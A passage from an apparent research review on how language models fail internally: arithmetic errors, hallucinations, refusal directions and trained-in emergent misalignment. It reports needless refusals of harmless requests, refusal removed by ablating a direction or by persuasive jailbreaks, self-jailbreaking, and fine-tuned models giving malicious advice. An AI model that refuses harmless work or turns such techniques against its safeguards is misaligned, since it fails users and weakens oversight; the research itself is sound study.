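| Word problems | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |
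| Best simpler method | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |

The fingerprints worked better than the simpler methods when the classifier was trained on errors from the same kind of problem, but they transferred poorly to other kinds. A classifier trained on arithmetic did little better than guessing on word problems, and two combinations of training and test problems did worse than guessing. Training on all three kinds mostly solved this, so one classifier can learn several kinds of error, but it needs examples of each.

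Even on arithmetic, the classifier would raise many false alarms. In 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 would be wrong. To catch 95 per cent of these errors (114), the classifier would also flag about 3,660 correct steps, so only 3 per cent of the flagged steps would be wrong. A stricter threshold would give fewer false alarms but miss more errors. When Zhao and colleagues plotted the fingerprints in two dimensions, the wrong steps formed a dense group inside the wider spread of right ones. They describe many errors as computational "near misses".

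The features' activity and influence mattered more than the shape of the graph, despite the word "structural". Removing the statistics on activity and influence lowered the AUC on arithmetic from 0.925 to 0.883, while removing those on the graph's connections lowered it to 0.909.

The main results also use a graph from the last token of the finished step, after the model has written any wrong number, so the classifier could be detecting a consequence of the mistake. With a graph from just before the step, the AUC was 0.860 on arithmetic and about the same as in the main results on word problems. This is better evidence that the model's activity differs before an error occurs.

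### Predicting an error and explaining it

A signal predicts errors if

P(*wrong* | *signal present*) > P(*wrong* | *signal absent*).

To explain a particular error, a researcher has to identify something in the model's computation that, if changed while the prompt stayed the same, would have made the model answer correctly.

Errors can be predicted from the length of a problem, without looking inside the model. Llama 3.1 8B got 94.8 per cent of arithmetic expressions with three operators right, but only 52.8 per cent of those with ten. Across the four lengths that Zhao and colleagues used, counting the operators would distinguish right from wrong final answers with an AUC of about 0.75. This figure is for whole solutions and can't be compared with those for single steps. A classifier trained on internal activity might therefore partly learn to recognise long problems. Zhao and colleagues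 checked for this on arithmetic, and their method kept its advantage among problems of the same length.

A signal inside the model can also predict errors without causing them. The "cryptographic keys" feature in GPT-2 small predicted failure on the indirect object task well, but removing it did not fix the failures. Zhao and colleagues therefore intervened on two of the wrong steps their classifier had flagged.

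In the first, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly calculated 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 7 by 14 and got 98. The graph contained a highly active feature for multiplication in the last layer. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model calculated 14 + 7 = 21 instead and then got the correct answer, 147.

In the second, the expression was −(5 + (4 × 9)). The model reached 41 but then subtracted it from −1, which gave −42. This time the researchers amplified a multiplication feature, and the model multiplied 41 by −1 to get the correct answer, −41.

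These interventions explain the two errors better than the classifier does. But these are only two cases, and the researchers do not report how often such repairs fail or whether the same changes would spoil correct steps. The two errors also needed opposite changes, because multiplication was too strong in one and too weak in the other, and a developer could not tell from a high classifier score which change to make.

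Correcting an error does not always explain it, because a strong enough push towards the right answer will correct almost any error, whatever the cause. Patching in both directions between similar prompts, one answered correctly and one incorrectly, gives more convincing evidence. Even a true explanation may predict errors poorly. If Nikankin and colleagues are right that weak support for the right answer explains the errors, the total support would be of limited use for predicting them, because it differed so little between problems the model got right and those it got wrong.

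The four studies fit the relations between failure and the mechanism of success as follows.

| Failure | Matching of right and wrong cases | Closest relation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sums (Nikankin and colleagues) | None | Outweighed, or partly not running |
| Accepting a repeated error (Bertolazzi and colleagues) | Same templates, with one number changed | Bad input |
| Correct sum not readable (Brauer and colleagues) | None | Not running, or running and giving a wrong sum |
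| Wrong steps (Zhao and colleagues) | None, but some results by problem length | One case of outweighed, one of not running |

The bad-input relation has the best support, because the comparison runs as usual and supplying the missing sum improves the verdict. One could also call the mechanism itself inadequate, since it never fully checked the arithmetic. Two relations remain possible for the wrong sums in Llama-3 8B. Some neurons may stay inactive on problems their rules cover, or they may respond normally while others give more support to a wrong number.

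None of these failures clearly requires a different mechanism. But Nikankin et al. and Bertolazzi et al. both found their circuits on prompts that the models got right, so their searches would probably miss components that are active only when a model gets the answer wrong.

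## False statements of fact

Research on how models recall facts also began with correct answers, but several later studies started from false ones. These studies make it possible to check how much the original explanation already covered.

### How a model recalls a fact it gets right

Given the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", a model should continue with "Apple". Geva and colleagues divide the process in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J into three steps:

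1. Multi-layer perceptrons in the early layers enrich the subject, adding related information at the last token of its name. In GPT-2 XL, the state at the end of "Iron Man" comes to favour words such as "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark".
2. Information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the enriched subject.

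To find the order of the steps, they stopped the last position from attending to other parts of the prompt. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the model's answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt in earlier layers cut it by 35 to 45 per cent.

To measure enrichment, they took the 50 tokens ranked highest by the subject's state and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia passages about that subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. In GPT-2 XL, it was 4.1 per cent for the average of the name's token embeddings, before any processing.

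All of this concerns correct completions, but it suggests that a wrong answer could come from a failure of either enrichment or extraction.

### Two places where recall can fail

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* that it was unclear whether findings about correct predictions carried over to false ones. A hallucination is a fluent but false or unsupported statement. They gave three models about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank prompts, each with a single right answer.

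They classified the errors by applying the logit lens to the output of the multi-layer perceptrons at the end of the subject's name. If the right answer ranked in the top 1 per cent of the vocabulary in at least one layer, they assumed that enrichment had worked and attributed the error to extraction. Otherwise they attributed it to enrichment.

| | Llama-2 7B | Pythia 6.9B | GPT-J 6B |
|---|---|---|---|
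| Right answers | 25,204 | 10,277 | 8,646 |
| Wrong answers | 25,478 | 31,110 | 23,831 |
| Errors blamed on enrichment | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Errors blamed on extraction | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

The top 1 per cent is a generous test. Llama-2 has 32 layers, so a word with a random and independent rank in each would pass with a probability of

1 − 0.99³² = 27.5 per cent.

Dependence between ranks in neighbouring layers lowers this figure, but large countries raise it because their names are plausible attributes of almost any place. Some of the errors attributed to extraction may therefore concern facts the model never had.

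GPT-J had more than twice Pythia's share of enrichment failures. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because GPT-J lacks general knowledge, but it was slightly more accurate than Pythia (26.6 against 24.8 per cent). The logit lens may instead be less accurate on GPT-J. Yu and colleagues warn that its readings are only approximate, especially in early layers.

Patching gives better evidence that the two groups differ. Yu and colleagues added noise to the subject's name, kept the cases where this shifted the model towards the right answer, and patched single components between the noisy run and the original one. The components with the largest effects were lower multi-layer perceptrons at the subject for enrichment failures, and upper attention layers just before the answer for extraction failures.

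The meaning of these effects is less clear. Noise cannot supply a fact that the model lacks, so where it helped with an enrichment failure, it may only have weakened the model's link to the wrong answer. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of patching. Its listed steps copy activity from the failing run into the noisy one, which tests whether a component is enough to bring the error back, but its interpretation describes copying from the noisy run into the failing one.

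Noise shifted the answer in 55 per cent of attempts on extraction failures but only 14 per cent on enrichment failures. This fits the idea that the models were already close to the right answer when extraction failed. Yu and colleagues also write that the models were less certain when enrichment failed, but their figures show slightly more certainty in those cases. Average entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was 4.54 for enrichment failures and 4.76 for extraction failures.

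Finally, they trained the models to retrieve the right answer in the lower layers and favour it over the wrong one in the upper layers. Llama-2 then answered 47.6 per cent of reworded questions correctly, compared with 41.8 per cent after ordinary training on the same answers. The targeted components seem to matter, but the training supplied the right answers, so the improvement does not show that the model had stored them beforehand.

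### Familiar names and the default "I don't know"

A chat model can also decline to answer, and the three-step account does not explain how it decides whether to.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the rest. They then searched for features that were active on one group and not the other, scoring each by

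(share of known entities on which it is active) − (share of unknown entities on which it is active),

or the reverse for unknown entities. They chose the features whose lowest score across the four types was highest, so that a feature for famous basketball players alone would not qualify. The "known" feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and the "unknown" one to "Michael Joordan".

Strengthening the "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B's chat version made the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline far fewer. The feature also made extraction heads attend less to the name, even when the name was known, so it interferes with the third step of recall.

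Anthropic's attribution graphs suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default. Asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features, which are active by default when the model is replying to a user, promoted this response. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppressed that group, and the model answered "Basketball". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) calls this default "counter-intuitive".

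The same arrangement can produce a confident invention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. The researchers' explanation has three parts:

1. Karpathy's name is familiar, so some of the familiar-name features become active, though less so than for Jordan.
2. These features suppress the "can't answer" features, even though the model cannot reliably name one of his papers.
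3. The model now has to produce some title, and Karpathy's association with deep learning favours a well-known paper on that subject.

The signal that allows the model to answer depends on how familiar the person's name is, even when the question is about a particular fact. Familiarity is usually a good guide to whether the model has the fact, but it fails when the person is famous and the detail is obscure. An invented answer sounds like any other because the model produces it in much the same way. In terms of the four relations, the mechanism for declining receives bad input.

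When the researchers strongly inhibited the familiar-name features, the model declined to name a paper by Karpathy. This supports the explanation, but it is one case, and the interventions had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Ferrando and colleagues also used large interventions, adding vectors about twice as long as the model's own internal state. These features are probably only part of the mechanism.

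### Not knowing, and being wrong despite knowing

A model may give a false answer because it doesn't know the fact, or despite knowing it. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separate these cases by asking the model each question six times with an ordinary prompt. They count a fact as known if the model is right every time and unknown if it is never right, and they set aside the rest. They then ask the questions about known facts again with a changed prompt.

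Even an instruction to be "entirely factual and precise" made the models get 4 to 12 per cent of the known questions wrong. Llama-3.1 8B, for example, changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Putting three false answers to other questions in the prompt raised the error rate to between 11 and 24 per cent.

Adding an instruction to be accurate corrected 9 to 51 per cent of the errors on known facts, but at most 3.2 per cent of those on unknown ones. The request for accuracy may explain little of this improvement. Simhi and colleagues had selected questions that the model got right with one prompt and wrong with another, so almost any change of wording should restore some right answers. They report that other wordings worked just as well.

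The models shared much more of their knowledge than of these errors. On TriviaQA's trivia questions, the facts that two models knew overlapped by about 0.8, where 1 means identical. Among the facts that both knew, their errors overlapped by only 0.1 to 0.36 in the reported comparisons. A collection of one model's errors is therefore a poor substitute for a collection of another's.

A model can also be confident in an answer that contradicts what it knows. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for these cases by adding a test of certainty:

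| | Ordinary prompt | Changed prompt | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not knowing | Never right | Not needed | Not tested |
| Wrong despite knowing | Always right | Wrong | Any |
| Confidently wrong despite knowing | Always right | Wrong | Above a threshold |

They set the certainty threshold where it best separated right answers from wrong ones, but between 10 and 40 per cent of the errors on known facts were still above it. One of their measures of certainty was a version of the margin, so not all of these errors were narrow choices between answers.

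Many of the same questions produced confident errors under two prompts, one written in the voice of a child with a school project and the other about two students taking a test. For Llama on TriviaQA, the overlap was 27 per cent, compared with less than 4 per cent for random groups of errors of the same size. Confident errors on known facts are therefore not just random.

This definition excludes a model that has learned a falsehood and repeats it every time. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) covered such cases by sampling 30 answers to each question and training probes to recognise different patterns of answers. The probes identified questions that drew more than ten different answers with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.90, but reached only 0.59 to 0.67 on questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Consistent mistakes therefore seem to leave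 a weaker internal signal than guesses do.

Orgad and colleagues also used a probe for correctness to choose among the 30 answers. This sometimes raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points where the right answer appeared only occasionally. They conclude that a model can encode the right answer while giving a wrong one. However, a probe's success does not show that the model can use that information.

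### Whether signs of error transfer

If false answers shared an internal sign, a probe trained on one set of questions should detect errors on another. Orgad and colleagues tested this on ten datasets. Their probes did well when trained and tested on the same dataset. For Mistral 7B Instruct, the AUC was 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.92 on both a mathematics set and a test of gender bias. The probes worked best when applied to the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital. On TriviaQA, applying them to the last token of the response lowered the AUC to 0.71.

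Most probes also scored above 0.5 on other datasets, but they rarely beat a much simpler method that uses only the lowest score the model gave to any token in its answer. When they did, it was mostly because they were trained and tested on tasks that need similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions. Much of the apparent transfer may therefore come from uncertainty already visible in the output.

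Their measure of transfer was also generous, because it counted

max(AUC, 1 − AUC),

which treats a probe that gets everything backwards as a perfect one. This can happen. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on simple statements were nearly perfect from layer 4. On negated versions of the same statements, however, their AUC was close to zero in layers 4 to 10, so they marked true statements as false and false ones as true. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well.

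Later work has improved transfer. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, suspected that probes were relying on clues such as answer length. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to judge whether that word was appropriate. Right and wrong answers received each word equally often, so the probe could not succeed using length alone. They trained the probes on TriviaQA and tested them on two other sets of factual questions, HaluEval and PopQA, using three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. *TriLens* (2026) compared three detectors across four datasets.

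| Detector | AUC on the training dataset | AUC on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Bhandari and colleagues, with "True" and "False" | 0.69–0.76 | HaluEval 0.68–0.74, PopQA 0.57–0.68 |
| Bhandari and colleagues, ordinary probe | 0.62–0.77 | HaluEval 0.61–0.69, PopQA 0.54–0.64 |
| TriLens | 0.907 (average) | 0.848 (average) |
| ICR Probe | 0.825 (average) | 0.738 (average) |
| SAPLMA | 0.778 (average) | 0.678 (average) |

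The new labels helped in five of the six transfer tests, though the two kinds of probe also use different positions in the text, which might explain part of the gain. All three datasets consist of factual questions, so the result is compatible with Orgad and colleagues' finding that transfer works best between similar tasks. TriLens transfers better, but it measures how uncertain the model's prediction is at each layer, so it could easily miss confident errors.

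Other 2026 results also depend on the task. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), a probe trained on TriviaQA with Gemma 3 4B reached 0.868 on biomedical questions and 0.721 on another general set. *Grounding Probes* (2026) studies answers that a supplied text does not support. Its probes reached 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering in a new dataset, but only 0.643 to 0.704 on summaries, although their training data included summaries.

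*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) offers a geometrical explanation. For each dataset, it computes the direction between the model's average activity on right answers and its average on wrong ones. The cosine between two datasets' directions was never above 0.154, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Directions within one dataset were about seven times as similar. A probe that follows one dataset's direction would therefore pick up little of another's.

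One detector may still work for different kinds of false statement, even if their signals differ. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B's internal activity for several kinds of true and false statement. The probes transferred well among five of these kinds, but failed on lies told to please the user. A probe trained on all the kinds did well on each, so a detector seems to need examples of every kind, as with reasoning errors. Llama-3.3-70B is well behind the leading models of 2026, whose internal activity outside researchers usually cannot read.

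### What the study of correct recall could have predicted

The three-step account predicted where recall might fail, and Yu and colleagues took their two kinds of failure directly from it. But they could not have worked out from it how often each kind occurs, and their estimates for enrichment failures alone range from 22 to 67 per cent.

Geva and colleagues did not find the default to decline, because they studied unfinished sentences, not a chat model's replies to questions. Anthropic's researchers found it without studying a false answer, by comparing a correct answer about Jordan with an appropriate refusal about Batkin. From this comparison, they predicted that activating the familiar-name features would make the model invent a sport for Batkin, and it did. The Karpathy case showed that a similar failure occurs without any intervention. Studying a wider range of correct behaviour can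 therefore reveal a mechanism that also explains errors.

Errors on known facts, by contrast, appeared only when the prompt changed. A researcher who had seen six correct answers in a row would have expected a seventh. The two studies by Simhi and colleagues do not trace how the model loses the right answer. It may fail to enrich the subject under the new prompt, or it may retrieve the fact and then favour something else. Their data are well suited to testing this, because they include questions that the model answers correctly under one prompt and wrongly under another. Patching activity between those two runs would show which step of recall had changed.

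## Failures to refuse and needless refusals

A false answer is wrong whatever the request, but whether a refusal is right depends on the request. A model can therefore be correct when it refuses or when it complies, and it can fail by complying with a request it should refuse or by refusing one it should answer.

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Success | Failure to refuse |
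| Harmless request | Needless refusal | Success |

In a study that keeps only correct responses, the model refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one, so harmfulness and refusal always go together. Any difference in the model's activity between the two groups of requests could represent either.

### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the internal activity over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, and used the difference between the averages as a direction. They measured this activity in the fixed chat-template text that follows a user's request and marks where the answer begins. Removing the direction from the models' activity sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests.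 Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous".

Arditi and colleagues did keep only correctly handled prompts for part of the study. They scored each prompt by

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the probability that the model's first token is one that usually begins a refusal, such as the "I" of "I cannot". They dropped harmful prompts that scored below zero and harmless prompts that scored above it. They describe this filter as applying to their test and validation prompts, and mention none for the 256 prompts behind the averages.

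A filter would probably have changed little there, because the models refused nearly all harmful requests. Three Qwen models gave harmful answers to 7 to 9.5 per cent of the requests in another test set, and at that rate they would have answered only 9 to 12 of the 128. The refusal direction therefore almost entirely contrasts harmful requests that the models refused with harmless ones that they answered. Arditi and colleagues compare refused and answered harmful requests only after deriving the direction, in a test of an attack on one small model. They acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

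Some simple algebra shows what the failures would add. Suppose that a harmful request adds a vector *h* to the model's activity, and that refusing adds a vector *r*. The differences between the cells are then

refused harmful − answered harmless = *h* + *r*

refused harmful − answered harmful = *r*

refused harmless − answered harmless = *r*

answered harmful − answered harmless = *h*.

Only the top comparison uses successes alone. It gives the sum of *h* and *r*, and adding more successes can't separate them. If the two estimates of *r* disagree, the simple model is wrong, and refusing a harmful request differs internally from refusing a harmless one.

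Interventions do not distinguish *r* from *h* either. Adding *r* should make a model refuse, but so should adding *h*, because the developers trained the model to refuse harmful requests.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied the two missing cases, harmful requests that the model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. They collected plainly worded requests of all four kinds for chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. They recorded the models' activity at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template, just before the answer. At each position, they checked whether the activity in each kind of failure was more like that for refused harmful requests or answered harmless ones.

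| Failure | Nearer cell at the end of the request | Nearer cell at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless request, refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

The failures therefore grouped by harmfulness at the end of the request, and by whether the model refused at the end of the template. Zhao, Huang and colleagues also derived a direction from each position, and in Llama 2 their cosine similarity was only about 0.1. *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions in Llama-3.1 8B diverge most in the late layers, so they might be hard to separate using only earlier layers.

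On this account, a model that answers a harmful request usually represents the request as harmful, but this does not trigger the refusal signal. This failure is closest to the case in which the mechanism behind correct behaviour does not run. In a needless refusal, the model represents the request as harmless but the refusal signal appears anyway, so something other than harmfulness must have triggered it.

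Zhao, Huang and colleagues raise the objection that the activity at the end of the template might still represent harmfulness, and that the failures might be requests the model has misjudged by that point. To test this, they asked the models whether a request could cause harm and told them to reply "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

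A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that "No" answers the question, whereas a real refusal would decline to answer it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues replied that the direction promotes whichever words mean refusal in context. If so, the unchanged "No" is hard to interpret, because a push towards negative words would produce it however the model judged the request.

Harmful requests provide a better test. The model answered "Certainly" for these requests before the refusal direction was added, and "No" afterwards. A direction that represented harm should have left the answer at "Certainly". The refusal direction is therefore not just another measure of harmfulness, although the "No" does not show whether the model's assessment of the request changed.

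These groupings are also averages, and individual failures can differ from them. Zhao, Huang and colleagues built a detector that classifies requests by the model's internal activity at the end of the request. It caught 75 per cent of the harmful requests that had got past Qwen2 through persuasive wording, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content, caught 17.8 per cent. For the remaining quarter, this activity looked harmless too, which fits the bad-input relation better.

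### Harmless training that weakens refusal

Well-trained models rarely answer plainly harmful requests. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, obtained many more such failures by training eight chat models further on ordinary data, such as general instructions and maths problems. Of the 138 resulting models, 84 answered a share of the harmful requests at least 10 percentage points higher than its original model did.

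Before this training, Cao and colleagues fitted probes to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the probes, unchanged, to the new models. The table shows the median share of the original separation that remained, where 1 means no change.

| Position | 54 models that kept refusing | 84 models that refused less |
|---|---|---|
| End of the request | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| End of the template | 0.87 | 0.38 |

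In the models that refused less, the probe missed a median of 39 per cent of harmful requests at the end of the template, but at most 3 per cent at the end of the request. Models that had started to answer more of the harmful requests kept less separation between harmful and harmless requests at the end of the template (a rank correlation of −0.87). Within a single model, the harmful requests that it answered had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

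This design has an advantage over comparing different requests. The original model refuses many of the same requests that the retrained one answers, so the request and its harmfulness stay the same. But the model changes, and further training disturbs the end of the template in general. The separation of a probe for request length also fell there, to 0.72 in the models that kept refusing and 0.58 in those that refused less. The harmfulness reading fell much further in the second group, so general disturbance can explain only part of the change.

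The LessWrong post *harmfulness directions in olmo* warns that a probe might also succeed by recognising typical wording. Cao and colleagues found the same contrast between positions with requests matched for length and with requests from new sources, though the probe was weaker on the new sources.

### Needless refusals

One explanation for needless refusals is that safety training teaches models to refuse in response to harmless wording. If the training data include "Write a step-by-step guide to robbing a bank", a model may come to associate refusal with step-by-step guides as well as with robbery. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) removed the harmful words from such examples and compared models' internal activity on the remaining text with their activity on harmless requests. The activity was more similar for harmless requests that the models refused than for those they answered.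 This suggests that harmless wording could set off the refusal signal even when a model has registered a request as harmless, though it does not prove that the wording caused the refusals.

In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) argue that needless refusals also differ inside the model from refusals of harmful requests. They gave Llama-3.1 8B harmless tasks that involved sensitive text, such as judging the sentiment of a question about killing. The model needlessly refused 48 of these, all in translation or sentiment analysis. They computed one direction by comparing refused harmless requests with answered harmless ones, and another by comparing refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones. The cosine between the two directions was 0.41 in layer 17.

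That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. In the notation above, Maskey and colleagues compared *r* with *h* + *r*, because their direction for harmful requests again contrasts the two success cells. If *h* and *r* are perpendicular, the cosine is

|*r*| / √(|*h*|² + |*r*|²),

which equals 0.41 when *h* is 2.2 times as long as *r*. The refusal signal could therefore be identical in both kinds of refusal.

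Unrelated directions could also have a cosine of 0.41. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that the activity of Llama-3.1 8B varies in only about 10 effective dimensions near the end of the template. With so few dimensions, chance alone can produce large cosines, and the 95th percentile for chance there was 0.51. Maskey and colleagues may have used a different position and layer, but the cosine of 0.41 needs a similar comparison with chance before it can show much.

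The effects of intervening are easier to interpret. The table gives refusal rates from Maskey and colleagues with no intervention, with the general refusal direction ablated, and with a method that adjusts the activity differently for each task.

| | Before | General direction ablated | Task-specific method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 65% | 20% | 30% |
| Harmless requests with sensitive text | 55% | 25% | 0% |

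Ablating the general direction removed 69 per cent of the correct refusals and 55 per cent of the needless ones. Maskey and colleagues emphasise that this harms safety more than it helps. But the direction was derived only from correct behaviour, and it still controlled more than half of the needless refusals. The task-specific method removed all the needless refusals, so the general direction leaves out something about how they arise.

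That missing part is probably not a single component. When Maskey and colleagues copied one attention head's output from an answered prompt into a refused one, the most effective heads each reversed only 3 of 49 needless refusals. All these results come from single runs on small samples.

### One direction or several

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, question whether one direction is enough even for harmful requests. They searched for other directions that control refusal independently of the usual one, meaning that ablating either barely changes how strongly the other is present. They found several, though each additional direction had a weaker effect. They conclude that several independent mechanisms mediate refusal.

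If they are right, a model could fail to refuse while the usual direction looked normal. However, a search for directions that change behaviour may find ones that the model hardly uses when nobody intervenes. To show that the other directions matter in practice, a researcher would need to find failures that happened without any intervention, in which one of those directions had changed and the usual one had not.

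*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a distinct direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including cases where the model lacks an ability or the request is too vague. Steering along these directions still produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a shared core of features, with others that shape the style of each refusal. Distinct directions can therefore involve much the same decision to refuse.

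### How much carried over from the successes

Defenders of the original method can reply that the refusal direction predicts many failures. It controlled many of the needless refusals in Llama-3.1 8B, and at the end of the template both kinds of failure lie on the side that matches the model's behaviour. Arditi and colleagues also found that an attack that made one small model answer harmful requests had suppressed the direction. Wang et al. (2025), in *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, report that a direction derived in one language works in others.

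This is good support for treating the direction as a description of the last step before the answer. But the model computes its first word at the end of the template, so a signal there will tend to match that word whatever led to it. A weak refusal signal therefore shows that the model is about to answer, but not whether it failed to detect the harm or detected it and is answering anyway.

A model that answers a harmful request may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it and still not refused. A developer would need to know which happened, because Cao and colleagues point out that the two problems call for different repairs. In the first case, the model needs to relearn the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, while in the second it needs a better link between harmfulness and refusal. Researchers could tell the two apart only by examining harmful requests that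 models had answered.

The link may also differ between models. Reblitz-Richardson patched activity between 42 pairs of matched requests in OLMo-3 and found that the model's refusal responds to a narrow signal of harm and hardly at all to other moral content. Refusal in Llama seems to draw on moral content more broadly.

### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, so it may not have decided whether to refuse when the request ends. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave four such models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. For each request, they generated five separate pieces of reasoning, then five answers from each piece. On some requests, a model refused after one piece of reasoning and complied after another, but its answers from the same piece were almost perfectly consistent. Small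 differences in the reasoning's opening sentence could decide whether the model refused.

These requests provide refused and answered cases that are equally harmful, so subtracting one group from the other would remove *h*. Yamaguchi and colleagues instead derived their refusal direction by comparing requests that the models consistently refused with ones they consistently answered, and the refused ones were probably more harmful on average. Ablating this direction increased harmful answers in all four models, but less reliably than in models without written reasoning. It also typically lowered scores on reasoning tests by 5 to 30 per cent.

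Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, likewise conclude that refusal in one reasoning model depends on both its internal activity and its written reasoning. The model normally refused all the harmful requests they used to derive and test the refusal direction. Their experiments therefore show how an intervention can overturn a refusal, but not why the model sometimes fails to refuse without an intervention.

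Two studies of failures suggest different answers to that question. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) traced a refusal signal through the reasoning of poorly aligned models. In many of them, the signal stayed strong during the reasoning and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. A small set of attention heads worked against refusal, so this is a plausible case of the outweighed relation.

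*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes a model that became more willing to answer harmful requests after training on mathematical reasoning. In its main example, the model's internal activity showed a strong signal that the request was harmful early in the reasoning, but the signal weakened as the model reasoned towards complying. The failure is therefore closer to a case of bad input, since the model represented the request as less harmful by the time it answered. A monitor that measured the signal only just before the answer could miss this failure, even though the signal was stronger a few sentences earlier.

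## Misaligned behaviour that researchers trained in

Researchers can collect many wrong sums and needless refusals by running a model on ordinary prompts, but misaligned outputs are harder to find. Chat models rarely deceive by default, and when one outputs a false statement, it is often unclear whether it was deceiving, mistaken or playing a role. Many researchers therefore train a model to misbehave and study the result, which they call a model organism. They know the behaviour is there because they trained it in, and they can produce as many examples as they need.

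### Narrow training and broad misconduct

Betley and colleagues made the best-known model organism in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. As Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, 20 per cent of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6 per cent of its answers to 48 questions fixed in advance were. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same insecure code as material for a security course.

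At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers took three steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity, which gave them 2.1 million features.
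2. They measured how active each feature was before and after the bad fine-tuning, on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misconduct, and kept 1,000 features that had become more active.
3. They strengthened each of these in the original GPT-4o and kept the ten that caused the most misconduct while leaving no more than 10 per cent of answers incoherent.

The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to the speech of morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a persona. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misconduct in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm.

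The researchers' explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many characters from its original training text. They think fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model more likely to imitate characters who would give such advice, and who also behave badly in other ways.

The toxic persona feature also worked as an early warning. It became noticeably more active when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the model still scored zero on the misconduct test.

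*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. The researchers compared each model fine-tuned on bad medical, legal or security advice with a copy fine-tuned on good advice in the same field, so that changes due to the subject matter would cancel out. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, while fine-tuning on bad advice had never produced more than 35 per cent.

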